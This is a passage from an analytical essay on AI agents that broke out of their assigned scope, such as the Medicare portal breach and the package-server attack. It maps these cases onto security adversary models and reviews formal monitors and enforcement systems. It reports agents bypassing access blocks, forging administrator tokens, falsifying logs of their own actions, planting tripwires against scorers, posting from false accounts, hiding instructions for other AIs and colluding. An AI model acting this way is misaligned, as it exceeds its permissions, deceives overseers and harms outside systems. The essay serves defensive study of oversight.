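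These experiments are limited evidence about AISI's agent because the episodes come from different tests and a model may behave unnaturally when researchers edit its history. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it is also analysing AISI's incident.

### The Medicare portal

All these agents had instructions to hack something, but an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government server on June 19, 2026 had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m.

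OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

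It is less clear how much the agent knew. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, it "reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks". A block signals a limit, so the agent was probably aware of one. But it could have treated the blocks as technical faults to work around, and the published accounts do not include its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access during internal training and evaluation, which establishes that the agent lacked permission but not that it knew this.

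### Where the incidents fall on the scale

| Incident | Most likely step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Aware but indifferent | The agent's message that the reservation was another person's | Only the user's account is public, and the agent may have expected to be able to undo its test |
| Medicare portal | Aware but indifferent, or knowingly out of scope | Reports that it got past repeated blocks | Its reasoning is unpublished |
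| Hugging Face intrusion | Knowingly out of scope, with some deception | Agents' written reasoning about what the user had authorised | Investigators checked this in small samples |
| UK institute's test | Deceiving as a means | Posts from false accounts and a summary of the agent's reasoning | It may have thought the people were fictional |

The Hugging Face row covers hundreds of agents, which did not all behave alike. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that agents sometimes tried to conceal their behaviour. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13, so the placement is less certain for the agents that compromised OpenAI's package server in the weeks before.

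None of the four incidents gives good evidence of an agent aiming at harm. The agents' actions are better evidence on this point than a lack of harmful intent in their reasoning, because AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it at all. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the third-party system the agent reached during the Hugging Face incident was tied to the project behind the test, which suggests the agent was still working on its assigned task after it got out. The Medicare agent went from one source of health data to another, and OpenAI found no sign that it had deleted anything.

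### Accident or misalignment?

Some would say that an agent that knowingly takes a forbidden action is already misaligned. It has ranked its task above the rule, and that ranking is a wrong goal even if the agent intends no harm. In this view, calling the failure an "accident" wrongly shifts the blame from the model to its surroundings, because a better agent could have found the same route and not taken it.

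Anthropic now accepts much of this view. On July 30 it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. After the experiments, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, which it considers forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

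An agent can be misaligned without having a goal to harm. The argument from search requires the absence of that goal, but it doesn't require the agent to be aligned. Its fourth premise, no rejection, can hold because the agent is indifferent to the harm or because it decides to put the task above a rule it knows. Search and this kind of misalignment can therefore both be part of the explanation, since the search finds the route and the agent's priorities explain why the agent didn't reject it.

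The objection is right about the word "accident", which fits only the lower part of the scale and not the UK agent's false reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in another of Anthropic's incidents is a borderline case. The model recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and the test network could reach it. In reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This pattern looks like a careless mistake about permission.

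Critics also disagree about how much the agents' motives matter. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research puts more weight on the agents, which repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when those looked useful. Hobbhahn suspects that this behaviour is hard to train away, because several developers have seen it despite having billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

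Mitchell's description fits AISI's test well, since people had opened the internet connection and removed the filters, but it doesn't fit the Medicare breach, where the assignment was a question about spending. Hobbhahn's suspicion gained some support in September, when AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

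### What the label changes

Whether people call an incident an accident or misalignment affects which remedy they try first. If the agent's surroundings were at fault, the remedy is to repair them, as AISI is doing by adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Training is the remedy when the agent's priorities were at fault, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a new test.

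Anthropic also built simulated hacking tasks that could only be solved by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had kept its first label, closing the internet connection might have seemed a complete fix, and the company would have had less reason to look for the harmful behaviour that remains in the newer models. The connection still matters under the newer label, because Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and isolation works whatever the agent's motives are. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company blames both security controls and model behaviour for the UK incident.

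Some remedies depend on where an agent falls on the scale. Stating the limits helps an agent that is unaware of them and can help an indifferent one for a while. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

Monitors that look for bad intentions can miss agents that express none. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The hacking filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth.

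Victims have to defend against the same thing whether or not an agent acts with malice. The maintainer in the UK incident faced the same malicious code whether its author was a criminal, an agent that mistook the project for a game, or an agent that didn't care. On the morning of the Medicare breach, only the portal's own access controls protected the data from the agent. Services Australia learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent on September 10, almost 12 weeks later. Its staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on September 15.

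## Which security model of an adversary fits

A defender who can't tell what an agent wants still has to decide what it might do. Security engineers record these assumptions in an adversary model, a description of what an opponent knows, can do and wants, and then judge a system against it. A full model also covers whether the opponent can adapt each move to what it has already seen, and whether it minds getting caught. The gym's booking system was probably safe enough against members who only tapped the buttons in an app, but it did nothing to protect other people's places from someone who sent commands straight to its API.

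Computer scientists have defined many models of an adversary, mostly for networks and cryptography. In several of them the adversary has no hostile goal, so these models may fit an agent that does damage without malice.

### Faults and open choices

The mildest model has no opponent, only random faults, such as a disk wearing out, whose probability doesn't depend on their effects. Engineers often also assume that separate parts fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of two disks has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing today, the chance of losing both is one in a million.

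Byzantine faults come with no such assurance. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some may be traitors. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) apply the term to "broken, misconfigured, or malicious" machines that depart from their specification in arbitrary ways. It therefore covers accidents, such as a loose cable, as well as sabotage. A system that tolerates Byzantine faults must keep working whatever the faulty machines do, usually provided that their number doesn't exceed a set limit.

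Researchers who study the meaning of programs use a similar worst case without assuming a fault or motive. A program may leave a choice open, for example by removing one name from a list without specifying which. Under demonic nondeterminism, an analyst treats every open choice as if an opponent made it. A choice between actions A and B guarantees a result only if both A and B guarantee it. If A leaves a stranger's booking intact with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.9, the analyst gives the choice the lower value, 0.9. A fair coin toss between them would give 0.945. The imagined opponent is only a method of calculation, and its "aim" depends on the claim the analyst is checking.

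A Byzantine machine can do anything, but the demon can choose only from the options the program leaves open. If an agent's tools let it cancel any reservation, the demon can cancel everyone's place in the class, but if the tools work only on its own user's reservations, the worst the demon can do is cancel Andrew's place.

### Opponents that learn as they go

An online algorithm, like a taxi dispatcher, has to answer each request before it sees the next. Researchers who analyze these algorithms distinguish two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but fixes the whole list of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

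Adapting cut the number of tries needed for the six-step exploit described earlier from about a million to about 60. Agents that use tools are normally adaptive because they read each reply before sending the next command.

### Cheats who would rather not be caught

Cryptographers study how groups can compute something together without showing one another their data. Bidders, for example, may want to know only who won an auction. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes the two kinds of adversary that the field traditionally considered. A malicious adversary may do anything, much like a Byzantine machine. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents came close to semi-honest behavior when they noticed one another's downloads in the package server's shared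 cache, although they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Protocols that protect against semi-honest parties are efficient but offer weak security, and in 2007 very few protocols that protect against malicious parties were efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell therefore defined a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies and politicians, who would be embarrassed if caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

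In the basic protocol, the first party prepares two scrambled copies of the agreed computation. The second party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy. If the first party tampers with one copy, it therefore has a 50% chance of being caught, and using ten copies raises that to 90%. The least demanding version takes only twice the work and bandwidth of a standard semi-honest protocol.

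Aumann and Lindell first tried two simpler definitions, and the reasons they failed also apply to monitoring agents. One definition called an adversary covert if no efficient test could distinguish its messages from honest ones. But the honest parties may not have the test that would expose the adversary, and an adversary that knows their test may evade it. The definition also gave no guarantee against an adversary willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of exposure.

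The next attempt required the protocol to catch every cheating adversary with probability ε. That is impossible for any ε above 1% if the adversary cheats in only 1% of runs, since even a perfect check would catch it in only 1% of runs. The final definition therefore ties the chance of detection to the chance of cheating. Similarly, a monitor that flags 1% of an agent's runs could be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how often the agent breaks the rules.

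The guarantee of detection holds against every adversary, including one that doesn't mind being caught. The adversary's motive affects only whether the risk of detection deters it. A detection rate above 30% would deter the hotel agent described earlier, but no rate would deter an agent that loses nothing by being caught.

### Opponents who follow their interests

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes rational adversaries, participants who deviate from a protocol "if and only if" doing so is in their best interest, and suggests that such behaviour may be easier to handle than malice. Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Rational Protocol Design*, apply the idea to an outside attacker who plays a game against the protocol's designer. In one version, each party corrupted reduces the attacker's gain. They show that a designer who knows the attacker's incentives can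 get around results that rule out security against an arbitrary attacker.

This matches the payoff premise most closely, with the agent's score as the payoff. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct in the UK institute's tests "genie behavior". That description fits an informal version of the same model, in which the score is the wish as literally stated.

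Real groups are mixed, and the BAR model of Aiyer and colleagues is named after their Byzantine, altruistic and rational members. Altruistic members follow the rules even when cheating would benefit them. An earlier version, Martin, Aiyer and colleagues' *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, distinguishes the other two by motive, with rational members deviating for their own benefit and Byzantine members for any other reason. The researchers used the model to build a shared backup service, which Aiyer and colleagues describe as the first to tolerate Byzantine users together with an unlimited number of rational ones.

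### Borrowed and issued authority

A program can cause harm without having any aim of its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas teaching slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler could write to the company's billing file but users could not. An attacker named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request.

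The July attack depended on several confused deputies. The agents could not reach the internet, so they got the package server, which could, to fetch pages for them. Hugging Face's servers opened a malicious dataset and returned private files that the servers, but not the agents, had permission to read. OpenAI also describes an agent that sent a web page containing a small program to a public screenshot service. The service's browser ran the program, which collected data from elsewhere, and the agent read the data from the screenshot.

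The deputy can also be another AI agent. In the UK tests, AISI found that one agent had planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

An insider starts with access that the owner granted on purpose. OpenAI gave its agents a shared password for the package server so that they could install software. In May, the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. In June, an agent used the password to get a genuine token for renewing its access, then submitted that token with a forged administrator's token. The server did not detect the forgery and issued a valid administrator's token.

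### The candidates compared

| Model | What it can do | Aim | Adapts? | Avoids detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | Break a part with some probability | None | No | No |
| Byzantine fault | Anything, in a limited number of parts | Any or none | Possibly | Possibly |
| Demonic choice | Any option the program leaves open | Whatever defeats the claim under test | Yes | Not considered |
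| Oblivious adversary | Fix every request in advance | Make the algorithm do badly | No | Not considered |
| Adaptive adversary | Choose each request after seeing earlier answers | Make the algorithm do badly | Yes | Not considered |
| Semi-honest adversary | Study whatever it receives while following the rules | Learn extra information | Within the rules | Not considered |
| Covert adversary | Break any rule | Gain by cheating | Yes | Yes, though it may accept some risk |
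| Rational adversary | Break any rule | Its own highest payoff | Yes | If exposure costs more than hiding |
| Byzantine-altruistic-rational | Differs between members | Differs between members | Possibly | Differs between members |
| Confused deputy | Use its own authority on another's instructions | None of its own | Its instructor may | No |
| Insider | Start from valid access and inside knowledge | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

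One agent can fit several of these models. "Insider" describes where it starts, "adaptive" describes how it uses what it learns, and "rational" describes its goal.

### What the agents actually did

Random faults should occur regardless of what the agent would gain. But 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board were ones no model had solved, and independent faults would not lead hundreds of agents to make the same attack on the same company.

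Random faults did occur. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that accidentally set off their own alarms and apologised to the board, and one that mistakenly posted under another agent's name. These mistakes disrupted the attack rather than causing it.

A rational model predicts exploits where honest success is blocked or difficult, and the 93% figure fits that prediction well. Some agents even estimated whether an exploit was worthwhile. One had written code to tamper with a program it expected the scorer to use. It estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%, so it removed the code minutes before submitting.

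The prediction failed in some of the UK runs, where agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task. The rational model may still fit these runs if the honest route was hard or the agent misjudged its chances. But any action can look rational if the agent's beliefs are chosen after the event, so anyone using the model for design has to specify the score beforehand. The AI models that Gui tested also fit the rational model poorly, because they kept searching for leaked answers in places that held none.

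Some agents also acted against their own interests. Among 100 that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an automated review tagged 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. One agent still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. It reasoned that its own chances were already close to nil, so the sacrifice was partly calculated. Others gave up time or took risks without seeing any benefit to themselves. The BAR model classes such agents as Byzantine, its category for any agent that is neither rational (they didn't gain) nor altruistic (they broke the rules). A rational model would fit them if the payoff were the group's success, but OpenAI had no reason to choose that payoff in advance.

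A covert model predicts that an adversary will hide its actions when exposure carries a penalty. The agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. At least 20% of those whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with that record. About 7% falsified parts of it in small tests, for example by making a command appear to return text that it had never produced. The UK agent's editing of its earlier posts also fits the model.

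The agents hid much less from everyone else. They rarely reasoned about avoiding human reviewers, and they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, even though many spelled out their plans there. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, since a scorer with the full record could have read that reasoning too. Perhaps the agents never considered that a human might read it, or expected no penalty if one did. Either way, the prospect of a person reading the logs later would not have deterred them. These rates of concealment may be too low, because the evidence would not include concealment that succeeded.

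An agent can also evade a restriction without concealing its activity. The UK agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm.

### What caution costs

The case for a Byzantine model is that it doesn't need a theory of why the agent acts as it does. A safeguard that holds whatever the agent does will still hold if its designers are wrong about the agent's score, beliefs or loyalties. The unexplained UK runs and the self-sacrificing agents are therefore no problem for this model.

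The drawback is that defenders spend effort stopping acts that no task would reward. If an office agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. Most of that time goes to guarding against acts such as deliberately misspelling the user's name in every letter. If 20 of the actions could harm an outsider or cause irreversible damage, checking only those takes 20 minutes.

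Assumptions about motive can also make protection possible where it otherwise isn't. Byzantine agreement is the task of getting a group of computers to settle on one value although some are corrupt. A standard result is that no protocol can do this when half or more are corrupt. Groce, Katz and colleagues, in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, show that this limit need not hold if the adversary has certain natural preferences. Simple remedies, such as giving an agent full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, can also count as protection if the adversary is assumed to be rational, but not if it may do anything.

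These savings depend on knowing what the agents are scored on, which can be hard to tell from their surroundings. OpenAI ran the hacking test itself, yet its agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Few people would have predicted that a spreadsheet task could reward an attack on a package server. An engineer who uses a rational model has to know what the agent thinks earns points, what earned points in training, and whether the agent counts other agents' success as its own.

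The BAR model looks like a compromise. A designer would assume that most agents follow their scores and that a few do something inexplicable. That assumption works for a backup service whose users are separate people with separate computers, but it may fail for agents that run on the same AI model, because they could all do the same inexplicable thing at once.

### Agents that work together

Cryptographers, including Aumann and Lindell, usually assume that one adversary controls all the corrupt parties. This is a good starting point for agents that can communicate. If three reviewing agents each miss 10% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same harmful plan one time in 1,000. If they collude, or are copies with the same blind spot, this happens one time in ten. Voting is no safer, since over 90% of the established agents on the July board joined the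 attack and a majority vote among them would have approved it.

Colluding agents can also adapt as a group even when no single agent can. The scorer in the hacking test ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could learn from its own result. To get around this, agents left behind scripts, called tripwires, that reported to the board when the scorer touched certain files. One tripwire revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used that information to target their own tripwires better.

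Agents don't have to run at the same time to work together. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found decryption material and code for forging access tokens that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. They used these to make themselves administrators again. The accounts that one UK agent left behind for others worked the same way. Blocking direct messages therefore doesn't stop agents from working together if they can write to a place that others will read.

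Treating such a group as a single adversary is still pessimistic, because its members can coordinate poorly. The July agents quarrelled over shared files and ignored one another's instructions to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead. But the agents also fixed some of these weaknesses. After the mix-up over names, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys for signing their messages, though one apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

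### A default and when to relax it

For harm that is irreversible or falls on people outside the task, a sensible default is to treat an agent as an adaptive insider and its choice among permitted actions as demonic. This means that nobody should rely on the agent to avoid the worst permitted action, even though the model doesn't assume it will look for one. Agents that can leave information for one another count as one opponent. This default takes less work than a full Byzantine model because engineers can shrink the set of permitted actions instead of checking every action in it. They have to enforce that limit outside the agent and assume the agent can use any flaws in the enforcement, since the July agents got well beyond what anyone had permitted.

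A rational model is reasonable for the remaining harms if an honest report of failure earns full marks and the developer has tested what the agent believes about its score. The agent should also have no way to pass discoveries to others. New training can change what an agent pursues, so the developer has to repeat the tests afterward.

A covert model relies on deterrence, so it also requires evidence that the agent changes its behaviour when it expects a penalty, and a measured detection rate. Engineers can measure that rate by planting violations for the monitor to find. By the rule of 59, a monitor that catches all of 59 randomly chosen violations has a detection rate above 95%, with 95% confidence. This applies only to violations like the planted ones, and an agent that learns how the monitor works may find other kinds. A random-fault model suits parts that do no searching, such as disks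 and network links.

Engineers can use a relaxed model without giving up the stricter one. Security proofs for Bitcoin usually assume that honest participants control most of the computing power. The paper *But why does it work* instead assumes that participants want to maximize their revenue, earning rewards for adding blocks of transactions and paying for the computing involved. The honest majority can then remain as a fallback assumption. A gym could combine two models similarly. Its booking system would refuse to let any agent cancel a stranger's reservation, whatever the agent's incentives. For lesser problems, such as agents that book before the normal window opens, the gym could work out what a member gains and remove that advantage.

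## Proving safety for every action the agent could choose

If the gym's server rejects every attempt to cancel a stranger's reservation, engineers don't have to estimate how often an agent will try. They need to check whether any permitted sequence of actions can still cause that harm.

To put this formally, take a system with a set of allowed starting states and a set of safe states, in which the harm has not happened. In each state, the interface permits certain actions. The claim to prove is:

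*From every allowed starting state, and for every finite sequence of actions that the interface permits, every state the system reaches is safe.*

If an action can have several outcomes, the claim has to hold for all of them, as under demonic nondeterminism.

This claim holds for any agent because the proof covers every sequence of actions the interface allows. A more capable model, a longer search or a hostile user would change only which of those sequences occurs. The probability p that a plan causes the harm is zero, so np is zero for any number n of plans the agent compares, and feedback between attempts can't help it find a plan that causes the harm. The proof rules out the premise that such a plan exists, but only for one harm and one interface.

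### A proof for the booking system

For the gym, the property is that no request changes a reservation owned by someone else. Suppose the app shows members only their own reservations. A tester could make and cancel a million bookings through the app, but every request would be about the tester's own reservations, so the tests would pass whether or not the server checks ownership. The property is still false if a single hand-written request can change someone else's reservation.

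Now suppose the server does check ownership. Each request comes from a logged-in account, and the server refuses to run any command that would alter an existing reservation unless that account is the reservation's recorded owner. Induction on the number of requests then proves two facts together: the recorded owner of every reservation is the account that made it, and no request has changed someone else's reservation.

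- *Before any request.* The second fact holds because nothing has happened yet. The first is an assumption about the records the system starts with.
- *From k requests to k + 1.* Suppose both facts hold after k requests. If the next request only reads, nothing changes. If it makes a new reservation, the server records the requester as the owner and leaves the others alone. If it alters an existing reservation, the server has just confirmed that the requester is the recorded owner, who is also the real one. Both facts still hold, provided that no command can rewrite the owner's name.

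Both facts therefore hold after any number of requests. The proviso matters because a developer could add a command that lets members claim a reservation by its number, but forget to include the check. An agent could then claim the stranger's place and cancel it as its recorded owner, much as the ScopeBench agents could take over a helpdesk ticket to read it. Testing the cancel command would not reveal the missing check, but anyone who tried to extend the proof to the new command would find that it fails.

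Such checks do block actions that agents attempt. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) placed a set of rules between customer-service agents and their tools. The rules stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which would have acted on something the customer did not own.

The booking proof covers only requests to the server. An agent could email the front desk, pose as the stranger and persuade an employee to cancel the stranger's place. It could log in with the stranger's password, because the server can identify the account but not the person using it. It could also reserve every free place in the class, which changes nobody's reservation but leaves no places for anyone else. The gym could limit how many places one member may hold, but that is a separate property and needs its own proof.

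### Checking states instead of sequences

An agent that chooses among 50 commands at each of 20 steps has about 10^34 possible sequences, far too many to test. The booking proof is based on states, so it does not require listing the sequences.

Reachability analysis does this systematically. A program starts with the allowed starting states, adds every state that one permitted action can produce from them, and repeats until nothing new appears. If it has found no unsafe state by then, none is reachable. When there are too many states to list, engineers look for an inductive invariant, a condition that meets three requirements:

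1. Every starting state satisfies it.
2. If a state satisfies it, so does every state that one permitted action can lead to.
3. Every state that satisfies it is safe.

With 50 commands, the second requirement takes 50 checks, however long the sequences are. The hard part is finding the invariant. "No harm so far" is rarely enough by itself. For example, the booking proof also needed the fact about recorded owners. The invariant may include states that the system can never reach, which can lead engineers to reject a safe design but not to accept an unsafe one.

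*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to check an agent's plan before it runs. In its example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours and has not yet flown any of the flights. An agent writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is 24 hours or less. For each point in the plan, the verifier builds a formula describing every possible combination of values there and a record of the calls that led to it. One path reaches the cancellation without any check for flown flights, so the verifier rejects the plan. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so a monitor also checks each call as it happens.

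### Blocking an action before it is too late

A harm can become unavoidable well before it occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake early enough to stop before the edge. The paper's method, shielding, blocks any action after which safety can no longer be ensured.

They work through a hot-water tank whose controller is learning to save energy:

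1. The engineer writes down the safety rule. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.
2. The engineer adds a rough model of the surroundings. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out.
3. A program combines the two into a game with 602 states. The controller chooses whether the valve is open, and the environment chooses any flow that the model allows.
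4. The program marks the unsafe states as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a loss whatever the controller does, and repeats this until no more states qualify.
5. In operation, the shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid the lost states.

The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres nothing has gone wrong yet, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could bring the tank to 100. The controller can search freely among the remaining actions, and the guarantee holds even if the controller has learned nothing.

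Looking ahead matters for software agents too. Suppose the gym's rule had been that, when a spot opens, nobody else's actions may have left a member without their place in the queue. Cancelling the stranger's place days earlier doesn't yet break that rule. But the agent had no command to restore the place, so a shield that accounted for the possibility that the stranger would never rejoin would have blocked the cancellation.

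### Monitors and permissions

A reference monitor is a program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The agent must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, which should be small enough for engineers to verify. It works best with least privilege, the principle that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Fewer permissions leave fewer actions to reason about. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), a data owner sets the maximum access to their data, and the paper proves that the rules for a particular agent can only narrow that access.

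Some rules depend on what has happened before. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload a public report. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the same file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that examines commands one at a time cannot tell them apart. The paper's monitor, also called Tether, labels each file and passes the label on when data moves. After the copy, the report is labeled "sensitive", so the monitor blocks the second upload.

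Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's outgoing network traffic, and observes what it tries to do. It applies the changes to the real system only if the rules allow them. This partly solves the problem of agents that search by trying things on a live system, because a forbidden trial affects only the disposable copy.

The rules may contain mistakes. Sistla and colleagues used 24 rules, along with many exceptions, and proved seven properties of the whole set, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. The proofs hold for sequences of actions of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts only valid steps.

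### What enforcement has achieved so far

These recent systems do well on the rules they enforce. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (He et al., 2025) applies rules about the order of actions while the model is generating its next call. In tests of four models on 207 tasks, every run complied with every rule, while the alternatives reached at most 93% compliance. The average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives.

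*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into a gate that checks each tool call without consulting a language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tracks which earlier messages and files could have influenced each action. The table compares agents with and without such checks.

| Study | Setting | Violations or successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
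|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | Customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls, then none | 72.7%, then 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Direct attacks, read-only permissions | 57.9%, then 5.9% | 53.1%, then 12.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Attacks on a banking agent | 46.5%, then 0% | 79.2%, then 70.8% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Attacks through text the agent reads | 14.1%, then 0.9% | 83.7%, then 62.5% |

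The customer-service tests are the most relevant to accidents, because nobody is attacking the agent. In the airline version, Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke the policy. A more lenient reading of a rule about asking the customer to confirm lowers that figure to 36.8%. With the gate, the rate under the strict reading fell to 2.6%.

Enforcement can help an agent finish its work. On airline tasks, Palumbo and colleagues saw average success rise from 74.7% to 81.5%. One explanation, from *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), is that blocking a forbidden change can stop it from silently corrupting the records and making the task impossible to complete. The checks take little time, with a median below one millisecond in Palumbo and colleagues' airline and retail tests. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In another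 of their tests, runs took 35% to 104% longer.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. When given Tether's rules in writing, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

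The perfect score needs some discounting because it covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and because the researchers had refined the rules by testing them on the benchmarks' own runs. That tuning affects the rates of blocked attacks and false alarms, but not the seven proofs.

### The price in useful work

The simplest way to make every permitted action safe is to permit very few actions. In the worst row of the table, the agents could read records but not write to them, so most tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, success stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Restrictions therefore block more useful work when the harmful actions overlap more with the useful ones. An ownership check at the gym would block almost nothing useful, because members seldom have a good reason to cancel a stranger's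 place.

Even rare false alarms add up. If one task in 10,000 contains a harmful action, a monitor with Tether's error rate stops about 470 harmless tasks for every harmful one. People who see that many false alarms may switch the monitor off or approve everything. Some of Tether's false alarms came from commands that opened a secret file while searching a whole folder, so the monitor had to treat the file as read by the agent.

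Rules can also be wrong in ways that a proof of their enforcement would not reveal. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from an airline's policy and found that 37% of the candidate rules could not work as written. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools, including those that authenticate users. That mistake would be obvious right away, but a rule that is slightly too loose is harder to notice because everything appears to work.

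Permissions tailored to each task can also be too loose. Yu and colleagues reran Progent, a system in which a language model writes permissions from the user's request. Attacks still succeeded in 5.6% of cases, mostly on requests such as paying a bill "like last month". Such a request doesn't name the recipient's account, so the permissions couldn't limit payments to that account.

### Harms that are hard to define

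A monitor can enforce only rules that someone can state. Sistla and colleagues judge that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 22% to 28% of the runs in their two benchmarks, because recognizing it requires understanding the content. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a malicious line, and the file system records the same kind of edit as it would for a harmless one. Sankar and colleagues' guard checks tool calls but not replies, and attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without a guard.

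An agent can also obey a rule and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Yu and colleagues' gate lets a banking agent pay only recipients whom the user has named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

Safety is harder to prove when an agent could harm somebody else's system. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could prove that a program won't send a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would have to include the code of every server the program might contact. Engineers can more easily prove that the agent can contact only the servers on a list. But they would still have to prove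 that it can't harm those servers, and OpenAI's agents had permission to use the company's package server.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

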